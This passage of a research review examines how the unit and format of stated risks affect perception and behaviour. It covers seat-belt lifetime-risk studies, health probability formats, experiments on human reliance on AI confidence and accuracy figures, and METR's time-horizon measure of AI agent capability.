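Some attitudes did shift. A month later, people in the saturation group who had become more concerned about being hurt in a car outnumbered those who had become less concerned by 35 percentage points. The gap was 2 points among those who had received the lifetime message in a single session. In the group with no message, those who had become less concerned outnumbered the more concerned by 20 points. Reported belt use rose for 31% of the saturation group, 17% of the single-session groups and 6% of those who saw nothing. But it also rose for 14% of those who saw the drunk-driving film, which never mentioned belts, and the difference between 17%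 and 14% was not statistically significant. The saturation group had heard the message about twenty times and earned up to $40, compared with $8 for everyone else, so its larger changes are better evidence for the effect of repetition than for the effect of the lifetime unit.

The parking attendant's records of belt use are even less encouraging. Across all groups, use rose from 14.4% at the first arrival to 28.5% at the last departure. It rose most in the group that received no message, from 5.9% to 30.3%, or from roughly two people to ten. In the four groups that received the lifetime message in a single session, it rose by between 0.6 and 16.1 percentage points. Most of the overall increase occurred during the first visit, with use reaching 25.2% by the first departure.

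Schwalm and Slovic suggest two explanations. Participants may have noticed what the attendant was looking at, or the questionnaire's many questions about accidents may have made them think about seat belts. Either would raise belt use in every group, whichever message the group received.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unit either, because no group heard the per-trip odds alone. It does show that people can remember a cumulative figure without acting on it. Of those who received the lifetime message in one session, 87% later picked out the right odds of serious injury from five options. Over half of those who heard the message said they had previously thought the odds were lower. Yet people who heard it wore belts no more often than people who hadn't. The message also didn't build support for the law. A month later, attitudes towards fines for not wearing a belt had become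 more negative in every group.

### Testing the time period by itself

A lifetime risk is larger than a one-year risk, so people who judge it to be larger are reading correctly. The seat-belt studies didn't resolve how to tell such correct readings from bias. To detect a bias, researchers need to measure something that should stay the same when the time period changes, such as which of two products a person picks.

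Few experiments, at least in health research, have tested how the length of the period affects the way people read a risk. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on how lay people respond to the chance of a single health event. It is part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project and covers articles published up to 2020. Only two of its 466 findings concern the length of the period. One is about which version people preferred. The other is that people thought a lifetime probability was much higher than a 10-year probability. The reviewers rate this as weak evidence that longer periods raise perceived risk, and they point out that the lifetime number was itself higher. They found no evidence on whether the period affects intentions or behaviour. The review does not cover experiments on floods,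 earthquakes or traffic.

A newer experiment, *You've Been Framed* (Quaife and Chiandet, 2025), comes closer to a proper test. It asked 752 women who were using contraception to make eight choices, each between two imaginary contraceptives. The products differed in effectiveness, how often they had to be taken and whether they contained hormones. Sometimes the women saw effectiveness over one year (99%, 95%, 90% or 80%) and sometimes over three years (97%, 86%, 73% or 51%). The three-year figures are the yearly ones cubed, which assumes a constant risk. About half the women read how many users would not become pregnant, and the rest read how many would.

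Someone who chose consistently would pick the same product whether effectiveness was given for one year or three. Products that are 95% and 90% effective over one year differ by 5 points. Over three years, the same products are 86% and 73% effective, a difference of 13 points. The women gave a percentage point of effectiveness 10% less weight under the three-year figures, although the seat-belt reasoning suggests that the wider gap would make effectiveness matter more. Because Quaife and Chiandet state their trade-offs in points of yearly effectiveness, a point appears to mean the same protection under both periods.

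Showing three-year figures instead of one-year figures had a small effect. In the study's model, a woman would give up about 4.1 points of yearly effectiveness to avoid hormones if she saw one-year figures, and about 4.5 if she saw three-year figures. Showing failure rates instead of success rates had a larger effect, raising the weight women gave to effectiveness by 18%.

Quaife and Chiandet compare the 10% with the discount rate for future benefits in British health guidelines, which also comes to about 10% over three years. Discounting is a poor explanation because the same product gives the same protection in its third year whichever figure a woman reads. The result more likely differs from the seat-belt prediction because of the size of the risks. The insurance experiments suggest that people ignore a risk when it is small enough, but a 5% or 10% chance of pregnancy within a year is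 already large enough to worry about, so restating it over three years doesn't draw attention to a neglected risk. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no tiny risks. It also used hypothetical choices by well-educated volunteers, many of them recruited through Facebook groups.

Cumulative figures are still useful, because people are bad at working them out. Quaife and Chiandet cite an earlier study by Shaklee and Fischhoff, in which many people didn't realise that the risk of contraceptive failure builds up over time. Those who did realise it tended to underestimate the risk over longer periods. A ten-year figure therefore gives someone who plans to use a method for ten years information that most readers wouldn't get from the yearly figure.

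At a minimum, readers need to know which period a risk figure covers. Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*, give the example of a 7% risk of breast cancer, which would be high over the next five years but low over a lifetime. Health writers often leave the period out. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy* found that, of 198 guides that help patients choose between treatments, 143 stated the reference class but only 68 stated the period.

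### The same risk written in different ways

"1 in 10", "10 in 100" and "10%" state the same probability for the same unit and differ only in the written denominator, the number after "in". Experiments that vary this denominator are easier to interpret than those that vary the time period, because a reader who responds differently to the three versions is reacting only to the presentation.

Ancker and colleagues graded the evidence on several such changes. They call it strong when credible findings largely agree and insufficient when the findings conflict or are too few. The table shows their grades for the changes most relevant to failure rates and the number of findings behind each grade.

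| Change in presentation | Effect on how large or worrying the risk seems | Effect on intentions or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in X" instead of a percentage or "N in 100" | Seems larger: strong (22) | Stronger response: moderate (3) |
| "N in 100" instead of a percentage | No difference: strong (6) | Insufficient, conflicting (2) |
| Larger written denominator | Insufficient, conflicting (9) | No findings |
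| Longer time period | Seems larger: weak (1) | No findings |
| Stories about people who were harmed | Seems larger: moderate (4) | Stronger response: moderate (4) |

The result in the first row is the best supported. People tend to be more concerned by a 1-in-10 chance than by a 10-in-100 chance. Of the 22 findings, 16 show this effect, two of them only under some conditions, and six show no effect. Three findings concern intentions, and two of these, both highly credible, show that people were also more willing to act on a risk written as "1 in X".

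The "1 in X" format also makes risks awkward to compare. A reader who sees failure rates of 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,000 has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. The order is obvious when the same rates are written as 125 and 100 failures in 100,000 tasks. A companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), found that people calculate better with rates that share a denominator. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) compared the whole project's 1,119 findings with an international panel's advice on presenting probabilities to patients. They found strong support for consistent denominators and for avoiding "1 in X", but no format that is best for every purpose.

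This advice works for comparing two AI products per task, but it can mislead when the units differ. The invented office assistant fails in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, or 1 of every 20,000 decisions. With a shared denominator, these rates become 100 failures in 100,000 tasks and 5 failures in 100,000 decisions. The figures now look comparable, and the second looks 20 times better, although both describe the same failures.

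"Denominator neglect" means focusing on the number of people harmed and paying too little attention to the total they are drawn from. Someone doing this would find 130 failures in 10,000 tasks more alarming than 2 in 100, even though the first rate is lower. Ancker and colleagues report a classic pair of experiments in which the number harmed affected people's feelings more than the denominator did. But four of five other comparisons between large and small denominators found no difference in how likely the event seemed. In another experiment, pictures with larger denominators made people more worried about two rare side effects but not about two common ones. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is too mixed to predict how much changing "1 in 100" to "100 in 10,000" would matter.

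Some experiments tested the effect of leaving out the denominator, which is different from giving one that readers neglect. They compared a picture of only the people affected with a picture that also included everyone unaffected. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence as strong that showing only the people affected makes a risk look larger, although only five of the ten findings showed this and the other five showed no difference. Pictures of only the people affected are the closest that the health experiments come to a headline that gives the total number of AI failures in a day but not how many tasks the AI completed.

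Newer work disagrees with the review about percentages and frequencies such as "10 in 100". Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed 5,520 people in the United Kingdom about how to present the chance of dying from the disease. They recommend mainly percentages, with the expected number of deaths in 10,000 added for balance because that format makes the risk seem higher. They describe the effects in their surveys as generally small. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* also found that frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four imaginary cases. But in two of the cases, the true risks were 0.1% and 0.01%, and participants could answer only in whole percentages, so nobody could give the correct figure. Frequencies probably make a risk seem slightly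 larger in some settings, but a developer choosing how to show a failure rate has more reason to worry about "1 in X".

In the experiments that the reviews cover, adding digits after the decimal point made a risk seem larger and the figure harder to trust and remember. People may therefore be less likely to believe an AI developer who advertises a failure rate of 0.137% than one who advertises 0.1%. Trust in these studies means believing the number, not trusting the product it describes. The few experiments that compared percentages with other numerical formats found no difference in this kind of trust.

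Developers can also describe an improvement in relative or absolute terms. If a new version of the invented assistant failed in 1 task in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its developer could say that failures had halved or that the failure rate had fallen by 0.05 percentage points. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed over 100 studies of such comparisons and found that relative differences influence people more than absolute ones. A user deciding whether to stop checking the assistant's work needs to know the new failure rate, which neither statement gives.

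### How little the experiments say about behaviour

Most of this research measured what people thought or felt shortly after reading a number. The review by Ancker and colleagues contains 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seemed and only 67 on intentions or behaviour. Most of the studies behind those 67 relied on what people said they had done or would do. Only three changes in presentation had moderate or strong evidence of affecting intentions or behaviour: writing the risk as "1 in X", adding stories, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

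If Schwalm and Slovic had used only questionnaires in their 1982 experiment, they could have reported that a repeated message about lifetime risk made people more concerned and increased their seat belt use. They needed both observations in the car park and a group that received no message to learn that the increase couldn't be credited to the message.

### What carries over to AI

Almost all drivers complete a lifetime of trips without a fatal accident, so they can't learn the death rate from their own driving. Users of AI often see enough failures to learn how reliable their system is. The best agent in the simulated office tests by Barres and colleagues failed on about a third of single runs. A user who gave it ten similar tasks could expect about three failures, and would soon know more about how it handled that work than they could learn from a published average. After the first week,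 it probably matters little whether the developer states such a system's failure rate per task or per year.

Rare failures are more like car accidents. The invented assistant's user may go months without a failure, and each unchecked task that turns out fine is a small reward for not checking. Slovic and colleagues give the same explanation for why people stop wearing seat belts. Their account may apply more strongly to AI, because a wrong figure in a summary is much easier to overlook than a crash, and a failure the user overlooks also rewards not checking. Published figures are therefore most useful for failures that are rare or hard to notice.

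A failure that users learn about may influence them more than the published rate does. In most of the experiments that used stories, accounts of harm to particular people made the same stated risk seem larger. Seeing the assistant pay the wrong account is more vivid than reading any of these stories, though the health experiments didn't test first-hand experience.

Cumulative risk also works less well as a warning when failures are common. It suited seat belts because the lifetime chance of a disabling injury was about one in three, which is high enough to notice and low enough to vary between safer and more dangerous driving. For someone who gives an AI 2,500 tasks a year, the chance of at least one failure is 92% if it fails once in 1,000 tasks and practically 100% if it fails once in 100. The second system fails ten times as often, but the yearly percentages look similar. The expected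 number of failures per year, 2.5 versus 25, shows the difference more clearly.

Extra caution is also less clearly useful with AI than with seat belts. Putting on a seat belt takes a few seconds and is sensible on practically every trip, so the researchers could treat any increase in use as a success. Most AI failures are not fatal, and checking every output can take more time than the failures would waste. A yearly figure that made users check more could improve their decisions or simply slow them down.

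A format that makes a risk seem larger can make people's estimates more or less accurate, depending on what they believed beforehand. Ancker and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of their analysis of perceptions, so their grades show only which formats make a risk seem larger. Many of the young drivers in 1982 had underestimated the lifetime odds of injury, so a message that raised their estimates made them more accurate. In the side-effect experiment, people rated their own risk above the probability they had just read, so a format that raised their ratings further would have made them less accurate. Some AI users expect too much of a system and others too little, and a more alarming unit would lower both groups' expectations.

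To test whether a unit improves reliance, researchers have to give people a mix of AI outputs already known to be right or wrong. They can then count how many wrong outputs people catch and how many right ones they reject.

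## Experiments on how people rely on AI after seeing a reliability figure

Researchers have varied whether people see a reliability figure for an AI system, whether the figure covers the whole system or a single answer, and how accurate the figure is. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same failure rate per task, per hour, per decision and per lifetime and then measured how much they relied on the system, so the existing experiments give only indirect evidence about units. Unlike the research on seat belts and medicines, though, they record how often people accept right and wrong advice.

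The closest study to a comparison of units is a Chinese survey about cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people what levels of traffic risk they would accept from human drivers or self-driving cars. According to *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, the survey stated the risks both per person and per kilometre driven, and the results were similar. People wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

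The unit may still matter, because a unit that made driving sound more dangerous would do so for both kinds of car and could leave the ratio between them unchanged. The survey also measured the risks people called acceptable, which can be far from the risks they take. Half of the respondents accepted a yearly risk of death from human-driven cars of about 2 in a million. China's estimated road death rate was about 90 times higher, and people there still travel by car.

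### Percentages and frequencies for a single answer

Health researchers have often compared "10%" with "10 in 100". In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) made a similar comparison using an AI's confidence in its advice on each case. Their 50 participants, mostly young and well educated, judged whether the skin marks in 15 photographs were benign or cancerous. After each judgement, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15.

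One group saw no confidence figure. Another saw the AI's raw confidence, such as 82%, and a third saw a figure adjusted to match the AI's real accuracy more closely, such as 72%. The last group saw this calibrated figure as a frequency: in 100 samples like this, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign. The table covers the cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

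| Confidence display | Cases | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Raw probability | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Calibrated probability | 23 | 14 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 21 | 12 (57%) |

Differences this small could easily arise by chance, so the experiment found no format that reduced over-reliance. Cao and colleagues didn't compare the formats on under-reliance, but their totals give a rate for all four groups combined. Participants disagreed with a correct AI answer 289 times and kept their own wrong answer in 135 of those cases (47%). When they disagreed with the AI, they therefore switched to its answer 53% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The advice still raised their accuracy from 53% to 67%, because the AI was usually right when they disagreed. But they showed no overall ability to tell its good advice from its bad, and they would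 have reached 80% by accepting all of it.

The frequency format had some advantages. People who saw it switched more often when the AI was more confident, while switching in the other groups was not clearly related to the AI's confidence. Also, when participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, people who had seen no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while people who had seen the frequency became 2.5 points less confident.

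Following the AI's confidence more closely did not protect participants from its confident mistakes. Half of the 86 cases in the table came from one photograph of a cancer, which 43 of the 50 participants first judged correctly. The AI called it benign with a raw confidence of 94%, which gave participants who took that figure seriously good reason to switch to the wrong answer.

The frequency display also used different numbers from the percentage display. The researchers calculated its second number by squaring the confidence, so 90% became 81 in 100 and 60% became 36 in 100. This widened the gap between a confident and a doubtful answer from 30 points to 45. People may have responded to the larger gap, and an experiment would have to show the same single number in both formats to find out.

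### When the confidence figure is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. Participants identified whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

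In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks and then thirty more, with no feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high. People with the overconfident AI scored 41% on the study's measure of accepting wrong advice, compared with 28% for people who saw accurate confidence. The underconfident AI raised the measure of rejecting right advice from 73% to 83%. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was accurate, 7.2 when it was overconfident, and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

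In a second experiment, another 126 people got extra information during the practice tasks. They read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and learned whether each of their answers was right. At the end of the practice, they also learned how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated.

Knowing that the AI was overconfident or underconfident did not improve participants' results much. With the overconfident AI, the measure of accepting wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but the measure of rejecting right advice rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points instead of 7.2, a difference that is not statistically significant. With the underconfident AI, people's reliance did not change significantly. Participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate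 as before.

The warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The AI in the experiment was overconfident by only 10 points, so anyone who applied the example literally would have underrated it. Li and colleagues also introduced the warning and the feedback together, so their results can't separate the two effects. A developer who knows that a confidence figure runs high would probably do better to correct it than to publish it with a warning.

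### One figure for the system or one for each answer

The experiments on confidence do not show whether people could manage with a single average for the whole system. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of figure in a study of 272 people. Participants read short profiles with details such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice profiles, they judged forty that counted towards a bonus. The AI was right on 80% of them.

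People without the AI got 78.0% right, and people who saw only its answers got 79.0%. Those who were also told that the AI was right 80% of the time got 79.6%. Scores were higher when each answer came with the AI's confidence (82.5%) or with its accuracy on similar people (81.5%). Only these two groups did significantly better than people without the AI.

The 80% figure raised people's odds of agreeing with the AI by about 31%. The estimated rise was almost the same when the AI was right (32%) as when it was wrong (33%), though the estimate for wrong answers is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A similar rise is expected, because an average doesn't show which answers are wrong. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an accuracy figure raised reliance even when the figure was 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than a coin toss. Those people may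 have taken the presence of a figure as a recommendation.

Behzad and colleagues chose the profiles so that half of the AI's errors came with a low reliability figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answers, people who also saw either kind of figure for each answer followed fewer of the errors marked with a low figure and more of the errors marked with a high one. How much such figures help therefore depends on how often the AI's wrong answers come with high figures.

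The AI's accuracy on similar people is a per-task rate with a narrower reference class. The researchers used the model's past mistakes to sort people into groups, then showed the share of right answers in the relevant group. These group rates worked about as well as the model's own confidence, which is encouraging for developers whose systems can't give a dependable confidence for each output.

### Probabilities and explanations

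Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how university students respond when an AI also explains its answers. In their first experiment, 27 students read that the AI was about 76% accurate, then worked on RAVEN puzzles, which ask for the missing panel in a visual pattern. The students were right 37% of the time at first and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

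The 76% was a rough average of the accuracy of two AI models. One had solved 87.9% of the puzzles in a standard test set and the other had solved 10 of 16, so the average described neither well. It was also a poor guide to how often the AI was right when students disagreed with it. The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 52% of the cases where it and the student initially disagreed (108 of 206). Overall accuracy also counts the cases where they agreed, in which the student had little reason to question whether to rely on the AI.

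Two further experiments compared predicted probabilities for each possible answer with explanations written by a language model. One used RAVEN puzzles and the other used questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and the researchers chose questions on which the AI was right six times out of ten. "Recovery" in the table means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

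| Task and support | Agreement with right AI answers | Recovery from wrong AI answers | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| RAVEN, explanations | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The RAVEN results only weakly suggest a trade-off in which explanations persuade people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Neither agreement nor recovery differed significantly across the support conditions. The two groups in the table also had different AI models, so answer quality and support quality changed together.

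On the LSAT questions, explanations clearly helped more than probabilities. Students could compare a written argument with the wording of the question, which is hard to do with a description of a visual pattern. The probabilities were also poor, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers when researchers asked how confident it was in each option. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who saw the probabilities did no better. Nobody had calibrated the probabilities in either experiment, so the results can't show whether accurate ones would help more than explanations.

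The students could have made better use of even the uncalibrated RAVEN probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have performed if it had made the final choice. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with the students' 60.5%. The improvement came from accepting 95% of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, the rule reached the right answer slightly less often than the students did. In this group, under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance.

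### Reliability that people read about and reliability that they see

Whether a stated accuracy changes behaviour depends partly on what people expected. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and half the participants learned how many it got right. Switch rates in the table are shares of all guesses, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed.

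| AI accuracy | Switch rate, accuracy hidden | Switch rate, accuracy stated | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants who saw no figure expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Stating a lower accuracy corrected that expectation and prevented the harm done by the worst AI. Stating 60% hardly changed anything because participants already expected it. A published failure rate should therefore change users' behaviour most when it differs from what they assume. However, this experiment included no AI that was better than people expected.

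Participants often relied on the AI poorly even when they had accurate information about it. They switched to the answer of an AI with a stated accuracy of 20% for 14% of guesses, though they had no good reason to, since random guessing would be right a third of the time. With the best AI, they would have been right 60% of the time if they had always accepted its answer, but they were right only 46% of the time when its accuracy was stated and 48% when it was not.

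Overconfidence probably explains much of the second shortfall. These participants were right on about 37% of their first guesses, but their confidence averaged about 60%, so the AI seemed no more accurate than they were. Users have to compare an AI's accuracy with their own to decide whether to defer to it, and a published figure gives them only the AI's accuracy.

The stated figure was also more relevant to the participant's task than any figure a developer could publish. It counted the AI's correct guesses on the same five transcripts the participant saw, whereas an ordinary published rate comes from other people's tasks.

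In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They also saw a summary afterwards that included the percentage of errors, so the experiment combined experience with a stated figure. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what that chance was worth to them.

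Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the AI to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, when the AI's record would have justified a fall of 20. Some of the gap may come from dislike of risk, or from participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the AI's instructions themselves.

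Anthis and colleagues had expected an AI that failed on simple diagrams to put people off more than one that failed on complex diagrams. Average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. An overall error rate would not distinguish the two AIs either, although a sensible user would give them different tasks.

None of these experiments compared people who were told a failure rate with people who learned the same rate only through experience. The income study comes closest. All its participants learned after each profile whether their answer had been right, so even those who never read the 80% figure could see how often the AI was wrong. That may be why stating the figure improved scores by only 0.6 percentage points.

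### Overall accuracy and the chance that an alarm is right

A single accuracy figure can be particularly misleading for automated aids that give warnings instead of answers. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people search for threats at 100 sites photographed by drones while keeping a drifting circle centred on a screen. An automatic detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at each site. Participants could check the photographs themselves, but had to leave the circle to do so.

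The detector's overall accuracy is the share of sites where its announcement was correct. Its hit rate is the share of threats that set off an alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is the share of alarms raised when a threat was present. The table shows three of the five versions of the experiment.

| Threats in 100 sites | Overall accuracy | Hit rate | Alarms that were right | "Clear" signals that were wrong |
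|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 80% | 8 of 44 (18%) | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| 30 | 66% | 80% | 24 of 52 (46%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| 50 | 70% | 80% | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

In every row, the detector catches 80% of the threats and raises a false alarm at 40% of the safe sites. Only the number of threats changes. When threats are rare, there are many safe sites that can cause false alarms, so false alarms outnumber correct ones.

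A sensible person would respond differently in each row. With 10 threats, most alarms are false, so it makes sense to check the photographs before reporting one, but a "Clear" is nearly always safe to accept. With 50 threats, an alarm is right two times out of three and a "Clear" is wrong one time in four. Someone who read only that overall accuracy had risen from 62% to 70% might check the "Clear" signals less carefully, even though they had become more likely to be wrong. The hit rate is the same in every row, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

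The same problem would arise if the invented office assistant marked doubtful tasks for review. Suppose it marked 80% of its failures and 1% of its correct tasks. In a year of 2,500 tasks, it would mark 2 of the 2.5 expected failures and about 25 correct tasks, so only 7% of its marks would be right. Checking the 27 marked tasks would still be worthwhile, because it would take 54 minutes and save 1,200 minutes. The unmarked tasks would fail about once in 5,000, too rarely to justify a 2-minute check. Yet overall accuracy would rank this system, at about 99.0%, below one that marked nothing, which would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no failures.

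After each site, participants in the drone experiment learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust in it. Chung and Yang sorted them into three groups by how these ratings changed. One group updated its trust roughly as the evidence warranted, another swung sharply up and down, and the third hardly trusted the detector and was the least likely to follow it without checking. Even people who see a system's results one by one draw different conclusions about it, which limits what any published figure can do.

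### What these experiments can't show about units

In nearly all of these experiments, each task contained a single decision, so a 20% failure rate per task was also a 20% failure rate per decision, and participants could not confuse the two. The AI also never worked unattended for hours, so a rate per hour would have meant little. Participants usually saw every answer before accepting it. The bidding study came closest to delegation because people had to decide whether to use the AI before seeing its output.

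The systems in these experiments also failed much more often than many that people use at work. The lowest failure rate in any of the experiments was 10%, and the rate reached 80% in the game-show study. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 tasks is harder to study, because a participant who saw 40 of its outputs would have a 96% chance of seeing no failure. In the income study, a typical participant judged 50 profiles in about 15 minutes. At that pace, seeing one failure would take about five hours on average. Researchers could plant extra failures, but then the stated rate would be false and attentive participants might notice.

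Short sessions are another limitation. The studies of skin marks, incomes and game shows averaged 15 to 30 minutes, and a mistake cost participants at most a few dollars. Raees and Papangelis point out that reliance may change as people keep using a system, and that most experiments pay less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance. They also note that AI-generated text and other material often has no single right answer. The experiments mostly use questions that do have one, which makes them less like a request to draft a contract or plan a trip.

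Trust ratings, an easy substitute for measuring behaviour, often fail to match it. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the group with the overconfident AI accepted far more wrong advice. In the LSAT study, students who saw probabilities rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but agreed with only 55% of its right answers. If a company changed the unit of its published failure rate, its customers could therefore trust the product more without relying on it any better.

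## What AI developers and evaluators publish, and how readers take it

Most published scores for AI agents are success rates per task, which count a five-minute job and a five-hour job equally. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published since March 2025. METR fixes the success rate, usually at 50% or 80%, and reports how long a task can get before an agent's chance of completing it drops to that level.

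### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results:

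chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, T is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which corresponds to a b of about 0.8. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully described the model as able to do two-hour tasks or 25-minute tasks, depending on the success rate it chose.

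An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week may soon find out which of these groups the job falls into.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent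 models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Faisal gives no success rate for the week-long tasks, but Astra probably fails about half of them, because METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. This estimate is rough, and Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new suite are also estimates.

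### Human working time and running time

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for a task, but readers often take them to be how long an AI can work alone. This misreading comes first in a list of misinterpretations written for METR by one of the original paper's main authors, and METR's own explanation of the measure also begins by correcting it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

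The misreading could lead to poor decisions about supervision. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and works five times as fast as a person. A user who thinks it can safely run for 10 hours might leave it overnight with a project that would take a person 50 hours. That is five times the agent's horizon, so its chance of success would be far below 50%.

The outlook is better if the night's work consists of 50 separate one-hour jobs. METR counts that as a one-hour task done 50 times, because people could easily divide it among themselves. In what METR calls a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system. Users therefore need to know how much the parts of their work depend on each other, as well as how many hours it takes.

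Readers also need to know whose hours METR counts. Its testers had little background knowledge of each task, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows a company's software well may take two hours to fix a fault that would take METR's testers six. Comparing those two hours with the published horizon would make the agent look more suitable for the job than it is.

### Imprecise measurements on an uneven scale

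A single horizon figure is much less precise than it looks. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the task suite contained few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were estimated.

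*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. An error as large as the typical difference between two testers could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

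The time horizon is therefore better suited to tracking AI progress than to describing one product. METR's author similarly calls the slope of the trend more important than any particular model's horizon, but a user choosing an assistant cares more about the particular model.

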